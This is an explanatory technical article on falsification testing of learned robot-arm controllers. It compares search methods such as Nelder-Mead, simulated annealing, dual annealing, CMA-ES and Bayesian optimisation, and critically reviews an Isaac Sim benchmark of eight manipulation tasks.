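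The training reward is also already available as a score. It is calculated at every time step, and its sum over a run can give a smoother trend than a minimum. However, as the hovering peg showed, a run with a better total can still break the requirement, so the tester needs a formula to decide whether it was met. Designing a reward to match a requirement also takes expertise and a lot of manual adjustment, according to Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues. The robustness score needs less of this work, but it is usually a single number for the whole run. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict it, they had to give every step the score of its entire run. CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 contest, is designed to combine the advantages of both. After each step it estimates how much the current behaviour is contributing to a violation, and it uses that estimate to reward a learning agent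 that chooses the next input.

Engineers can also write their own score, called a fitness function, to steer the search towards conditions they suspect will cause failures. MARTENS, the framework for camera-guided arms, uses one based on the vision network's error. ATheNA, another contest entry, takes a weighted average of a hand-made function and the robustness score. Khandait and colleagues report that the weight on robustness ranged from 0 to 0.8. It was zero for two gear-change requirements, where the hand-made function pushed the throttle and brake towards particular patterns. ATheNA's developers found these patterns by reverse-engineering each model, which would be much harder for a learned policy on an arm.

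A hand-made function also can't be used to confirm a counterexample. If a run has a robustness of +2 and a hand-made score of −6, their equally weighted average is −2, even though the run meets the requirement. The tester must therefore check the sign of the robustness score separately.

### Missed pegs and collisions

A missed peg usually leads to a retry or a spoiled part, while a collision can damage the arm or injure someone. The combined formula covers both, but its score doesn't distinguish them. With the normalised margins above, a peg that stops 3 millimetres short scores −0.3, and so does a successful insertion with a peak force of 26 newtons. It is usually better to write two formulas, ◇(d < 0.01) for the task and □(f < 20) for harm, and to search on each.

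The same change can affect a controller's success rate and its dangerous behaviour differently. The eight-task benchmark's results page, *RQ2*, reports a separate measure for each. Random noise in the arm's commands strongly affected the measure of dangerous behaviour for cube stacking, although cube stacking was not among the tasks whose success rate fell most noticeably.

In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 household tasks in Isaac Sim with a Franka arm, each with a safety requirement written independently of the goal. A run can therefore succeed safely, succeed unsafely, fail safely or fail unsafely. When they tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), 6 to 21 per cent of each fine-tuned model's successful runs broke the safety requirement. Two of the models had almost the same success rate, 32.0 and 31.8 per cent, but one broke the safety requirement in 23.8 per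 cent of all its runs and the other in 17.5 per cent.

An arm can satisfy a harm formula by doing nothing. If it never touches anything, it scores +20 on □(f < 20), the highest score possible. Peng and colleagues found that models they had not fine-tuned for the tasks were safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs but succeeded in under 2 per cent. In at least half of the safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Fine-tuning raised one model's overall violation rate from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent because the arm touched something in many more runs, even though the model became safer in those runs. A tester who finds no violation of a harm formula should therefore check that the arm was attempting the task.

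The choice of operator also affects which runs count as violations. In one group of tasks, the arm must not lift a jar until the jar is closed. The ordinary "until" requires the jar to be closed eventually, so an idle arm violates it. Peng and colleagues use "weak until", which also holds if the jar stays unlifted for the whole run. The idle arm then fails the task but not the safety requirement, which seems right. Their pass/fail monitors record which clause failed and at which step, but not how close a safe run came to a violation, so a guided search would need margins for the same clauses.

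### The smallest deviation that breaks a requirement

The score described so far measures how close a run came to violating the requirement. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring how far conditions must depart from normal before a violation becomes possible. They call this robustness too, but it describes the controller rather than a single run. For example, a peg policy that fails when friction is 10 per cent above normal is more worrying than one that fails only when friction triples, even if both failing runs score −0.003.

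Let δ₀ be the normal physical parameters, such as friction and the mass of the peg, and let δ be a changed set. The search tries to

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖, subject to the lowest robustness score under δ being below zero.

The distance ‖δ − δ₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each change measured as a fraction of that parameter's permitted range. If friction changes by 0.1 of its range and mass by 0.2, the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22.

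The method has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer runs an ordinary falsification search under those conditions. The lower search continues past the first violation towards the lowest score it can find, because the upper layer uses that score to choose the next deviation. This takes many simulator runs. If the upper layer tried 100 deviations for the peg task and each lower search used 300 runs, the total would be 30,000 runs, or nearly 42 hours of simulated time.

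Each upper search tried 100 deviations, chosen either by random sampling or by CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. Random sampling often found more violations, but CMA-ES usually found smaller deviations that caused them. For a simulated lunar lander with a PPO policy, the average distance of violating deviations from normal was 0.40 to 0.42 with random sampling and 0.18 to 0.26 with CMA-ES. For a cruise-control system that rarely failed, random sampling found one violation in three attempts, while CMA-ES found at least one in every attempt. Neither method found a violation for a fuel controller within the permitted range of deviations.

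The argument for this approach is that small deviations are more likely in practice and so should be fixed first. This is plausible, but the distance does not measure probability. A shift in friction might be far more common than a camera tilt of the same normalised size. Deviations can also cancel out. If the cart becomes heavier and the force pushing it grows to match, the distance may be large even though the system behaves much as before. A heavier peg and a stronger grip could also offset each other, so an engineer would still have to judge which combinations of changes are realistic.

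## How the search methods work

Most search methods assume something about how the score varies from one input to the next. If the assumption is wrong for a task, the method can use all its simulation runs on a region of inputs that contains no failures.

### A constructed example

Suppose a search on the peg task varies only the position of the hole, x and y, within a square 20 centimetres wide. The score below is constructed for illustration and doesn't come from any real controller:

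J(x, y) = the smaller of 0.03 + 0.0002·[(x − 5)² + (y − 5)²] and 0.04·r − 0.02.

Here x and y are in centimetres, r is the distance in centimetres from (15, 15), and J is in metres. The first expression describes a broad dip whose lowest point is (5, 5), where the run still passes by 0.03 metres. The second describes a narrow funnel centred on (15, 15). Within 0.5 centimetres of that point, J is negative and the run fails. This failing region covers 0.2 per cent of the square, and the whole funnel covers about 4 per cent.

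No point outside the funnel scores below 0.03, so any lower score means the search has found the funnel. The budget is 300 runs.

### Random and corner sampling

Uniform random sampling makes every position in the square equally likely and assumes nothing about the score. With 300 runs it has about a 45 per cent chance of hitting the pocket, and it would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance. On average, about a dozen of the 300 runs land in the funnel, but the method does not use their low scores to choose later positions.

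A variant tries the corners of the input space, where every input is at its minimum or maximum. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends this because extreme values often cause violations in control systems. The same seems plausible for arms, since an arm at full reach has less room to correct an error. The number of corners doubles with each added input, from four with two inputs to 1,024 with ten. In the example, all four corners pass, the lowest with a score of 0.04. Ramezani's combined method alternates between corners and random points, so it would waste only four runs on corners here.

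### Nelder-Mead

The Nelder-Mead method moves a simplex, a shape with one more corner than there are inputs, towards lower scores. With two inputs the simplex is a triangle. Each step works as follows:

1. Rank the corners by score.
2. Reflect the worst corner through the midpoint of the other two, and run the controller at the new point.
3. If that point is the best so far, expand by trying a point twice as far from the midpoint, and keep the better of the two.
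4. If the reflected point would still be the worst corner, contract by trying a point closer to the midpoint.
5. If contraction doesn't help either, shrink the triangle by moving the other corners halfway towards the best one.

The triangle starts with corners at (11, 9), (12, 9) and (11.5, 10), which score 0.0404, 0.0430 and 0.0435. Reflecting the worst corner, (11.5, 10), gives (11.5, 8), which scores 0.0403, a new best. Expanding to (11.5, 7) lowers the score to 0.0393, so that point replaces the worst corner. After 17 runs, the best corner is (4, 5), with a score of 0.0302. The remaining runs shrink the triangle around (5, 5), and the search ends at a score of 0.03 without finding a failure.

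When the same method starts inside the funnel, at (14, 14), (15, 14) and (14.8, 13), it reaches (15.2, 15) on the sixth run and scores −0.012, which is a counterexample. The method follows a slope efficiently, but its success depends almost entirely on where it starts. *Nelder-Mead*, in the documentation for Xopt, an optimisation tool for particle accelerators, makes the same point and adds that the method is sensitive to noise and scales poorly to many inputs.

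### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing can leave a harmless dip because it sometimes accepts a worse score. In the version that Shi and colleagues use as their starting point, the search begins at a random input and makes a random change to it. If the new run violates the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise it calculates Δ, the new score minus the current one. It always moves to the new input when Δ is negative, and when Δ is positive it moves with probability

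exp(−Δ/T).

T is the temperature, a number that the search lowers as it goes. After a fixed number of steps, the search restarts from another random input.

Suppose the search has moved from (11, 9) to (9, 6), where the score is 0.0334, and then proposes (14, 11), where the score is 0.0534, so Δ is 0.02. At a temperature of 0.05, the probability of accepting is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. If the search accepts, it might next propose (14.5, 13.5), which is inside the funnel and scores 0.0432. It accepts this point automatically because the score is lower. A further move to (14.8, 14.8) scores −0.009, and the search ends with a counterexample.

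At a temperature of 0.005, the probability of accepting the same rise is exp(−4), or about 0.02, so the search would probably stay in the dip and end near 0.03. The outcome therefore depends on whether the search reaches the funnel while T is still high. If T falls by 5 per cent after each run, it drops from 0.05 to 0.005 in 45 runs. If it falls by 1 per cent, the same drop takes about 230 runs, most of the budget.

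The temperature has to suit the units of the score. A rise of 20 mm is 0.02 if the score is in metres but 20 if it is in millimetres, and at T = 0.05 the search would almost never accept a rise of 20. Nelder-Mead doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

### Dual annealing in SciPy

Dual annealing combines long random jumps with a local search. Zhou and colleagues used it on the eight Isaac Sim tasks. The Python numerical library SciPy includes an implementation, but its default settings don't suit a 300-run budget.

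Dual annealing draws its jumps from a heavy-tailed distribution, so very long jumps are common. According to *Dual Annealing implementation* (Gubian and Xiang, 2018), a jump past one edge of the permitted range re-enters from the opposite edge. At each temperature step, the search tries two points per input, or four points in the two-input example. Half of the jumps to these points change every input at once, and the rest change one input at a time.

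The acceptance rule also differs from the classical one. As the documentation page *scipy.optimize.dual_annealing* gives it, the default probability of accepting a rise is

[1 − 6Δ/T]^(1/6),

and zero if 6Δ exceeds T. For Δ = 0.02 and T = 0.05, the probability is zero, compared with 0.67 under the classical rule. In practice the default search is far from strict, because it starts at a temperature of 5,230. The code divides the temperature by the step number before applying the rule, but even at the fiftieth step a rise of 0.02 has a 94 per cent chance of acceptance. By then the jumps alone have used 200 runs. At these temperatures a typical jump is also much longer than 20 centimetres, and with the wrapping at the edges, the jumps that change every input are close to uniform random sampling.

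The local search sets the method apart from random sampling. It starts after the first temperature step and after any later step that finds a new lowest score. In the example, the first local search would probably end at the bottom of the dip. After that, only a point scoring below 0.03 can trigger another, and all such points are within 1.25 centimetres of the pocket's centre. They cover 1.2 per cent of the square, about six times the area of the pocket. From any of them, the local search only needs to follow the funnel down.

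SciPy's default local search, L-BFGS-B, needs the slope of the score, which it estimates by shifting each input very slightly and rerunning the controller. The estimate may be useless if a tiny shift changes the contacts or if the simulator gives slightly different results for the same input. SciPy lets the user choose another local method, such as Nelder-Mead, or turn the local search off.

SciPy's function looks for the lowest score, so by default it continues after finding a counterexample. The tester can supply a callback function that stops it when the score is negative, but during a local search the callback runs only at the end. The search can also exceed its limit on the number of runs, because a local search already under way will finish. Counting the runs and checking the score's sign inside the scoring function is safer.

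### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means trying inputs far from those already tested, and exploitation means searching more closely around the best input so far. Random sampling only explores, while Nelder-Mead mostly exploits.

Combining random sampling with local search can do much better than either alone. In the example, suppose the tester uses 250 runs for random sampling and then starts Nelder-Mead from the lowest-scoring point. That point is in the funnel if any of the 250 runs scored below 0.03, which happens about 95 per cent of the time. The local search then starts at most 0.75 centimetres from the pocket. Using all 300 runs for random sampling finds the pocket only 45 per cent of the time.

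This advantage depends on the funnel. If the pocket had a vertical edge, the score would stay high until the hole was within 0.5 centimetres of the pocket's centre. The 250 random runs would then find the pocket about 39 per cent of the time, and Nelder-Mead would spend the last 50 runs in the harmless dip. A peg that suddenly jams could easily produce a score like this. It is hard to know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to reserve much of the budget for exploration.

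### Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of inputs. It runs the controller on each one, selects those with low scores as parents, and combines pairs of parents into new inputs (crossover). It then makes small random changes to these (mutation) and repeats the process with the new generation. A population of 20 would use the 300-run budget in 15 generations.

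In the example, (14, 4) scores 0.046 and (6, 15) scores 0.050. Neither is near the funnel, but a child with x from the first and y from the second is at (14, 15) and scores 0.02. Mutating that child to (14.7, 15.2) lowers the score to −0.006, which makes it a counterexample. Crossover works well when a good value for one input tends to stay good as the others change. It is less useful when a failure depends on an exact combination. If an arm fails only when an obstacle is right beside the hole, combining the hole position from one scene with the obstacle position from another will usually leave the two apart.

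CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws each generation of points from a normal distribution. After scoring them, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the lowest-scoring points and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to lower scores. The distribution can therefore stretch along a diagonal valley of low scores, where changing one input at a time makes slow progress. It also widens when successive moves go in the same direction and narrows when they cancel out.

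CMA-ES usually uses a population of six for two inputs, which gives 50 generations in 300 runs, and a population of ten for ten inputs. Like Nelder-Mead, it uses only the ranking of the scores. It can also settle in the wrong place. A cloud that starts small near (5, 5) will probably shrink onto the harmless dip, while a wider one is more likely to include points in the funnel. Testers often restart CMA-ES with a larger population for this reason.

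### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the past runs and uses it to choose the next one. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every input. It relies on a function called a kernel that says how similar the scores of two inputs should be. A common kernel is

k = exp(−d²/2),

where d is the distance between the inputs, measured in units of a chosen length. At d = 1 the similarity is 0.61, and at d = 2 it is 0.14. Let f be the list of scores so far, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, and k* the list of kernel values between a new input and the tested ones. With an average score of zero and a starting variance of one, the prediction is

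μ = k*ᵀK⁻¹f, with variance σ² = 1 − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*.

With a single past run, these reduce to μ = k·f and σ² = 1 − k². The run lowers the uncertainty σ less at more distant inputs, to 79 per cent of its starting value at d = 1 but only to 99 per cent at d = 2.

The search chooses the next input by minimising or maximising an acquisition function, a formula that weighs the prediction μ against the uncertainty σ. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, including the lower confidence bound, μ − β·σ, where a larger β means more exploration. After j simulations, they use β = √(0.125·ln(2j + 1)), which is about 0.81 when j is 100.

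Suppose the model predicts 0.031 for a point in the harmless dip, with an uncertainty of 0.001, and 0.075 for an unvisited point near (15, 15), with an uncertainty of 0.06. The unvisited point has the lower bound, 0.026 compared with 0.030, so the search tests it next. If a few runs nearby show nothing unusual and the point's uncertainty drops to 0.01, its bound rises to 0.067 and the search moves elsewhere.

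Another acquisition function is the probability that the score will be below a target. Ordinary optimisation sets the target to the best score so far. Ramezani and colleagues set it to zero or lower, because falsification needs a negative score and a slight improvement on 0.031 would still be positive. With a target of zero, the point in the dip has practically no chance of scoring below the target, and the unvisited point has a chance of about 11 per cent.

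The method depends on a realistic kernel. If the chosen length is 5 centimetres, a few runs around the funnel can lead the model to predict nothing unusual between them, although the funnel is only about 4.5 centimetres across. The method also has trouble with flat scores, such as Ramezani and colleagues' example of a requirement on which gear a car is in. The score is one constant when the run passes and another when it fails, so it gives the model no more information than a pass/fail label.

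The calculations also become slow, because the computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs. Doubling the runs takes about eight times as much computation. Ramezani puts the practical limit of the standard method at roughly 15 inputs. Above that, the model's predictions are uncertain almost everywhere, especially at the edges of the input space, where the search uses too many runs.

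One remedy is a trust region, a box around the best input so far. TuRBO fits its model only within this box. It doubles the box's width after a series of improvements and halves it when progress stops. Once the box is too small, the search starts again with a new one. Another method, πBO, lets an engineer mark areas where failures seem likely, such as the far edge of the workspace, and gives this guess less weight as runs accumulate.

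### An adversary that acts during the run

The methods described above choose the whole input before the run starts. Reinforcement learning can instead train an adversary, a second policy that observes the run and chooses a disturbance at every step. For an arm, the disturbance might be a small push on the gripper or noise in the joint commands.

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an adversary for a simulated car transmission, where it controls the throttle and brake. It handles requirements of the form □φ. At each step the adversary receives the reward

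exp(−ρ) − 1,

where ρ is the current robustness score of φ. A violation makes ρ negative and the reward positive. If the run ends without a violation, the adversary updates its policy and tries again, so each training run counts towards the simulation budget.

The exponential gives large violations extra weight, so that maximising the total reward comes close to minimising the lowest score. Whether this works depends on the units. For example, one run might have margins of 5, 5 and −1 centimetres at three steps, and another might have 2 centimetres at each step. In centimetres, the rewards total −0.27 and −2.59, so the adversary earns more from the run with the violation, as intended. In metres, they total −0.088 and −0.059, so it earns more from the run that never fails. The exponential is almost a straight line for such small numbers, so the total reflects the average margin instead of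 the worst one.

An adversary is most useful when a run involves many decisions that must be coordinated. If a push in two directions can change every half second, a five-second run has 20 numbers to search. An ordinary search treats these as 20 separate inputs, but an adversary can learn a rule, such as pushing sideways when the peg is close to the rim. If only the hole position varies, the adversary makes just one decision per run, so watching the run helps little. The tester has to limit the disturbances to realistic ones, since a strong enough push will make any controller fail.

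### Choosing a method

The number of inputs often matters most. A failing region that spans a tenth of each input's range covers 1 per cent of a two-dimensional space but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one, where random sampling would almost certainly miss it. With ten inputs, Nelder-Mead needs 11 runs to set up its simplex. The page *minimize(method='Nelder-Mead')* in the documentation of an older SciPy release gives a default limit of 200 runs per input, or 2,000 runs for ten inputs. Even for two inputs, the limit is 400 runs, which is more than a 300-run budget. Reducing the number of inputs first can therefore help, for example by fixing the table texture when the controller doesn't use a camera.

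The longer each run takes, the more computation it makes sense to use in choosing the next input. Updating a Gaussian process may take longer than simulating a short peg run, in which case more random runs could be a better use of the time. For a VLA, a method that saves even a few dozen runs is likely to be worthwhile.

Noise means that the same input gives different scores in repeated runs, for instance because the policy picks its actions partly at random. In the example, the first Nelder-Mead step improved the best score by only 0.0011. If identical runs differed by 0.002, the triangle could easily move the wrong way. Averaging four runs at each point would halve the noise but take four times as many runs. A Gaussian process can model the noise, so it doesn't have to fit every small difference in score. With any method, a tester should rerun a counterexample to see how often the policy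 fails on it.

The method that finds one failure fastest is not necessarily suitable for finding many different ones. Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES tend to return to a failure they have already found. Restarting from distant points, or adding a penalty to the score near known failures, can help. A genetic algorithm can keep a varied population by rejecting inputs that are too similar. Adaptive random testing, which researchers have tried on VLAs, places new tests away from earlier ones.

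### Running thousands of scenes at once

These comparisons use the number of runs to measure search effort, which is reasonable when the simulator handles one run at a time. When Isaac Lab runs thousands of scenes together, the time a search takes depends mainly on how many batches it runs one after another.

In the example, a single batch of 1,024 random positions has about an 87 per cent chance of containing a failure, and two batches have about 98 per cent. Nelder-Mead needed several rounds to reach the pocket even when it started in the funnel, because almost every step depends on the result of the last. Methods that can propose many inputs before seeing any results therefore gain the most:

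| Method | Runs it can propose before it needs results |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The whole budget |
| Nelder-Mead | Usually one, or one for each separate simplex |
| Simulated annealing | One for each separate search |
| Genetic algorithm, CMA-ES | A whole generation |
| Bayesian optimisation | One in its basic form; a batch with TuRBO |
| Learned adversary | One for each copy of the scene |

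Sequential methods can still use the hardware. A tester could start 341 Nelder-Mead triangles at random places and run all 1,023 corners as one batch. Some of the triangles would almost certainly start in the funnel. CMA-ES could use a much larger population, although a generation of 1,000 may be wasteful if 50 points would be enough to find which way to move.

The inputs a search varies also affect its speed. According to *Isaac Lab*, a program can change object positions and joint states directly in GPU memory, but it has to set friction and mass through the CPU. A search over hole positions can therefore set up its batches faster than a search over friction. Cameras and large policies increase the memory each scene needs, so far fewer VLA runs fit in a batch.

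Parallel runs can help even without a simulator that runs thousands of scenes on one graphics processor. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes a system that starts several copies of a simulator, because a single run could take a minute or more, and collects their counterexamples in one table. The figures for batches of 1,024 are calculations from a constructed score, and a different method could do better in measurements on real arm tasks.

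## The Isaac Sim experiment on eight manipulation tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared random search, Nelder-Mead and dual annealing on eight tasks with a simulated Franka Panda arm. They released the study as a preprint in July 2023 and presented it in April 2024 in the industrial practice track of ICSE, a software engineering conference.

The researchers call their program the first falsification framework compatible with Isaac Sim. They also claim that it is the first in Python for physics simulators and Gym environments generally. The narrower claim about Isaac Sim is easier to defend, because the system built on Scenic and VerifAI already ran falsification searches on simulators in 2021. Three of the eight authors work at NVIDIA, which makes Isaac Sim. Any praise of the simulator should therefore be read with some caution, but their affiliation seems unlikely to favour one search method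 over another.

### The practitioner survey

The project began with a survey of Isaac Sim users. According to the project's results page, *RQ1*, the team emailed 75 researchers whose conference papers involved the simulator and posted invitations on forums. They received 17 responses from nine countries.

Of those who answered the question on testing, 93 per cent thought additional testing support was a good idea. A few of the 17 people probably skipped the question, since no whole number out of 17 gives 93 per cent (14 out of 15 would fit). The proposal is also easy to agree with, and the responses show some demand for testing tools but not necessarily for falsification.

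All the respondents thought that training was faster in Isaac Sim than in other simulators. However, 67 per cent said that the documentation lacked proper explanation, and 53 per cent did not find it easy to develop and test new reinforcement learning algorithms. Half thought Isaac Sim was more physically accurate than its competitors, and the other half were neutral or disagreed. This is fairly weak support for the physics, on which every counterexample depends, because the team had recruited people who already used the simulator and might be expected to favour it.

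### Eight tasks and five training algorithms

The benchmark covers rigid objects, soft objects and objects that the arm moves without grasping them:

- Point reaching: move the end of the arm to a given point in space.
- Cube stacking: grasp a cube and place it on another.
- Peg-in-hole: insert a cylinder into a hole.
- Ball balancing: keep a ball at the centre of a tray that the arm is holding.
- Ball catching: catch a thrown ball with a tool.
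- Ball pushing: push a ball across a table to a hole.
- Door opening: open a door with the gripper.
- Cloth placing: move a piece of cloth onto a table.

For each task, the input is the initial configuration of either the object or the target.

Zhou and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning algorithms and wrote a separate reward function for each task. Only PPO and TRPO produced working controllers. The other three, DDPG, SAC and TD3, are off-policy, which means they also learn from data gathered by earlier versions of the policy, while PPO and TRPO are on-policy and use only data from the current version.

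The researchers suspect that parallel training caused this result, but they say the explanation needs further research. Isaac Sim runs many copies of a scene at once (their published example uses 1,024), which produces a large batch of strongly correlated data at every time step. The settings of the three algorithms could also have been the cause, so the result doesn't show that off-policy training can't work in Isaac Sim.

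### Success rates in random trials

The experiment evaluated 16 working controllers, two for each of the eight tasks. Each ran 100 random trials of 300 time steps without noise in its commands and another 100 with noise.

Without noise, TRPO succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials on every task. PPO exceeded 90 per cent on six tasks, but reached only 85 per cent on peg-in-hole and 89 per cent on door opening. TRPO performed about as well as PPO on cube stacking, ball catching and cloth placing, and better on the other five tasks. It often took longer to train, up to twice as long for point reaching, peg-in-hole and ball pushing.

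Random noise with a variance of 0.25 lowered the success rate by less than 5 per cent on most tasks, and by more on peg-in-hole, ball balancing and door opening, which need accurate movements. The researchers conclude that both kinds of controller are robust to noise.

The conclusion that the controllers are "robust" applies only to the amount of noise in that experiment. Wang and colleagues, a team that included four of the same researchers, later used five of the eight tasks to develop a method for correcting a controller's actions during a run. They added noise to produce the failures they needed as examples. The success rate of the PPO policy on peg-in-hole fell from 82 to 43 per cent, and that of the TRPO policy on ball catching fell from 97 to 54 per cent.

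### What counts as success

Wang and colleagues list the signal temporal logic requirements that they took from the benchmark, along with the success rates of their PPO and TRPO policies:

| Task | Requirement in a five-second run | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching | Gripper finger within 0.24 m of the target at some point | 99% | 100% |
| Cube stacking | Cube within 0.024 m of its target, and not below it, at some point | 100% | 99% |
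| Peg-in-hole | Peg within 0.12 m of the hole throughout the last second | 82% | 92% |
| Ball balancing | Ball within 0.25 m of the tray's centre from the first second to the end | 98% | 100% |
| Ball catching | Ball within 0.1 m of the tool at some point | 100% | 97% |

Some of these requirements are easy to meet. The point-reaching task, for example, has a tolerance of 24 centimetres. When Wang and colleagues reduced it to 6 centimetres, the success rate fell to 66 per cent for PPO and 71 per cent for TRPO.

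Search methods can look equally good or very different on the same controller, depending on the tolerance. Random sampling would need about three runs on average to find a failure under the stricter requirement, so no guided method could do much better, but failures are rare enough under the looser one for guidance to help.

All five requirements concern the task, and none limits the contact force or forbids a collision. A counterexample is therefore a run in which the arm didn't complete its task, whether or not the run was dangerous. Zhou and colleagues did measure dangerous behaviour in their random trials. Noise strongly affected this behaviour in ball balancing and cube stacking, perhaps because the tray and the target cube leave little room for error.

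### The falsification test

The framework runs the usual falsification loop. Its monitor scores each recorded run using RTAMT, a Python library. The Nelder-Mead and dual annealing optimizers come from SciPy.

Zhou and colleagues turned each task into a standard Gym environment with a wrapper from SKRL, the library they used for training, so the framework isn't tied to Isaac Sim.

The researchers ran 30 searches per controller, each limited to 300 simulations. If each method had its own 30 searches, as the comparison implies, the test included 1,440 searches and up to 432,000 simulations, or 600 hours of simulated time. They compared the methods by number of successful searches, average time, and average number of simulations in the successful searches.

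Dual annealing did best overall, and Nelder-Mead performed poorly. Random search beat dual annealing in only two cases, ball pushing and peg-in-hole with the TRPO controller, each time by one successful search out of 30. Zhou and colleagues report that dual annealing had a noticeable advantage on the other tasks.

A difference of one search in 30 is well within chance, so the two exceptions are best treated as draws. If two methods each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about three searches, and even a gap of five would not be surprising.

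The overall pattern is stronger evidence. Taken literally, the report means that dual annealing beat random search in 14 of 16 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and there were no ties, dual annealing would win 14 or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But the success rates show that ties are likely on some of these tasks.

### What the success rates predict for random search

A controller's success rate in random trials can predict how often random search will falsify it, provided that both experiments use the same requirement and the same range of inputs. Both conditions seem to hold here. The monitor uses predefined formulas to check whether the arm completed the task. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's formulas to measure success, and their 82 per cent success rate for PPO on peg-in-hole is close to the 85 per cent in the original trials. The benchmark also specifies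 one permitted range of initial configurations for each task.

If a controller fails in a fraction p of random trials, random search needs 1/p runs on average to find the first failure. The earlier formula for N random trials gives the chance of finding one within 300 runs. In the table below, the first two success rates come from Zhou and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues, who trained with the same algorithms.

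| Controller and task | Failure rate | Average runs to first failure | Expected successful searches out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, peg-in-hole | 15% | 7 | 30 |
| PPO, door opening | 11% | 9 | 30 |
| TRPO, peg-in-hole | 8% | 12 or 13 | 30 |
| TRPO, ball catching | 3% | 33 | 30 |
| PPO, ball balancing | 2% | 50 | 29.9 |
| PPO, point reaching | 1% | 100 | 28.5 |
| TRPO, cube stacking | 1% | 100 | 28.5 |

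The predictions at the top of the table are firm. With 15 failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate is very unlikely to be below 8 per cent, and even at 8 per cent, random search would almost always find a failure. The predictions at the bottom are much less certain. A single failure in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, and over that range the expected number of successful searches runs from two to 30. For controllers with no failures in their trials, such as PPO on cube stacking, the success rate gives no useful prediction.

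The close result for TRPO on peg-in-hole fits these figures. Random search should find a failure all 30 times, so dual annealing, with one fewer success, would have found one 29 times. Dual annealing could miss failures that occur at 8 per cent of positions if its first local search settled in a safe region and used up much of the budget. If two numbers describe the hole's position, SciPy's version tries only five points before that search, and the controller would pass at all five about two times in three.

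The result for PPO on peg-in-hole is harder to explain. Random search should again find a counterexample in all 30 searches, so dual annealing cannot have succeeded more often. The noticeable advantage might refer to the number of simulations, but random search should need only about seven, so dual annealing could save few. The claim of an advantage on the other tasks may be a loose summary that doesn't hold for every controller. Alternatively, the falsification test may have used a different range of hole positions from the random trials, or a different version of the requirement.

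The results still make sense if the summary is loose. Both methods would almost always find a counterexample for controllers that fail in at least 2 per cent of runs, and dual annealing's advantage would come from the controllers that almost never fail. A guided search should help most with those controllers, as long as the score falls gradually towards the failures. But the evidence for dual annealing would then come from fewer than 14 controllers. For example, if six of the 16 comparisons were ties and dual annealing won eight of the other ten, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

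The budget of 300 runs is part of the problem, because random search can falsify most of these controllers within it. A budget of ten runs would separate the methods better on peg-in-hole. Random search would then succeed in about 24 of 30 searches on the PPO controller and 17 of 30 on the TRPO controller, so a better method could achieve a visibly higher success rate. For controllers that rarely fail, the budget would need to be at least 300 runs.

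### Why Nelder-Mead did badly

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the robustness score is highly nonlinear and has many local minima, and that Nelder-Mead got stuck in them.

This is plausible, particularly for tasks with contact. But Nelder-Mead could do badly even without many local minima. Suppose the PPO controller fails at 15 per cent of hole positions and each search starts at a random one. About four or five of the 30 searches would find a counterexample on their first run. If the others stayed near their starting points, few of them would find one later. Random search would succeed all 30 times on the same controller because it keeps trying new hole positions.

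SciPy's default settings could also keep the search close to its start. SciPy builds the first simplex by changing one starting coordinate at a time by 5 per cent. The benchmark measures positions from the base of the arm, so a hole half a metre away would move by 2.5 centimetres. If a coordinate starts at exactly zero, SciPy changes it by only 0.00025, or a quarter of a millimetre. The score may barely change over such short distances, particularly where almost every run succeeds. SciPy stops once the corners of the simplex and their scores are nearly identical, which might leave most of the 300 runs unused.

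A tester could find out which explanation is right by starting Nelder-Mead with a larger simplex and restarting it from a new random position whenever it stops. If it then did nearly as well as dual annealing, the original settings would have been the main cause of its poor performance. If it still did badly, the local-minima explanation would look stronger. Either way, the experiment's result is a good reason not to use a single Nelder-Mead search on tasks like these, though it is weaker evidence against using Nelder-Mead to finish a search that begins with random sampling.

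### Limits of the experiment

The searches varied only the starting state of one object or target, which usually takes a few numbers to describe. Random search does well in such a small space. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about searches that also vary friction, object size, obstacles and lighting. *ROBOGATE* runs such a search with a Panda and a UR5e, a six-joint arm fitted with a suction gripper.

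The comparison also left out genetic algorithms, CMA-ES, Bayesian optimisation and learned adversaries. Zhou and colleagues named the methods in Breach and S-TaLiRo as possible additions. They concluded that the best method depends on the task. This seems right, but they could test it only roughly with three methods.

The test shows that learned controllers with high success rates can still fail. It included no conventional controllers, so it does not show whether learned ones fail more often. The researchers see promise in combining learned and conventional control.

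The researchers did not replay the counterexamples on a physical arm, although they had built a platform with two Franka arms to study the difference between simulation and reality.

### Later use of the benchmark

Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to test MORTAR, which is meant to prevent failures during a run. They did not repeat the falsification searches. For each task and controller, they recorded 5,000 runs with noise and trained a small network to predict a run's robustness score from the current state and the proposed action. When the predicted score is too low, MORTAR adjusts the action before the arm carries it out.

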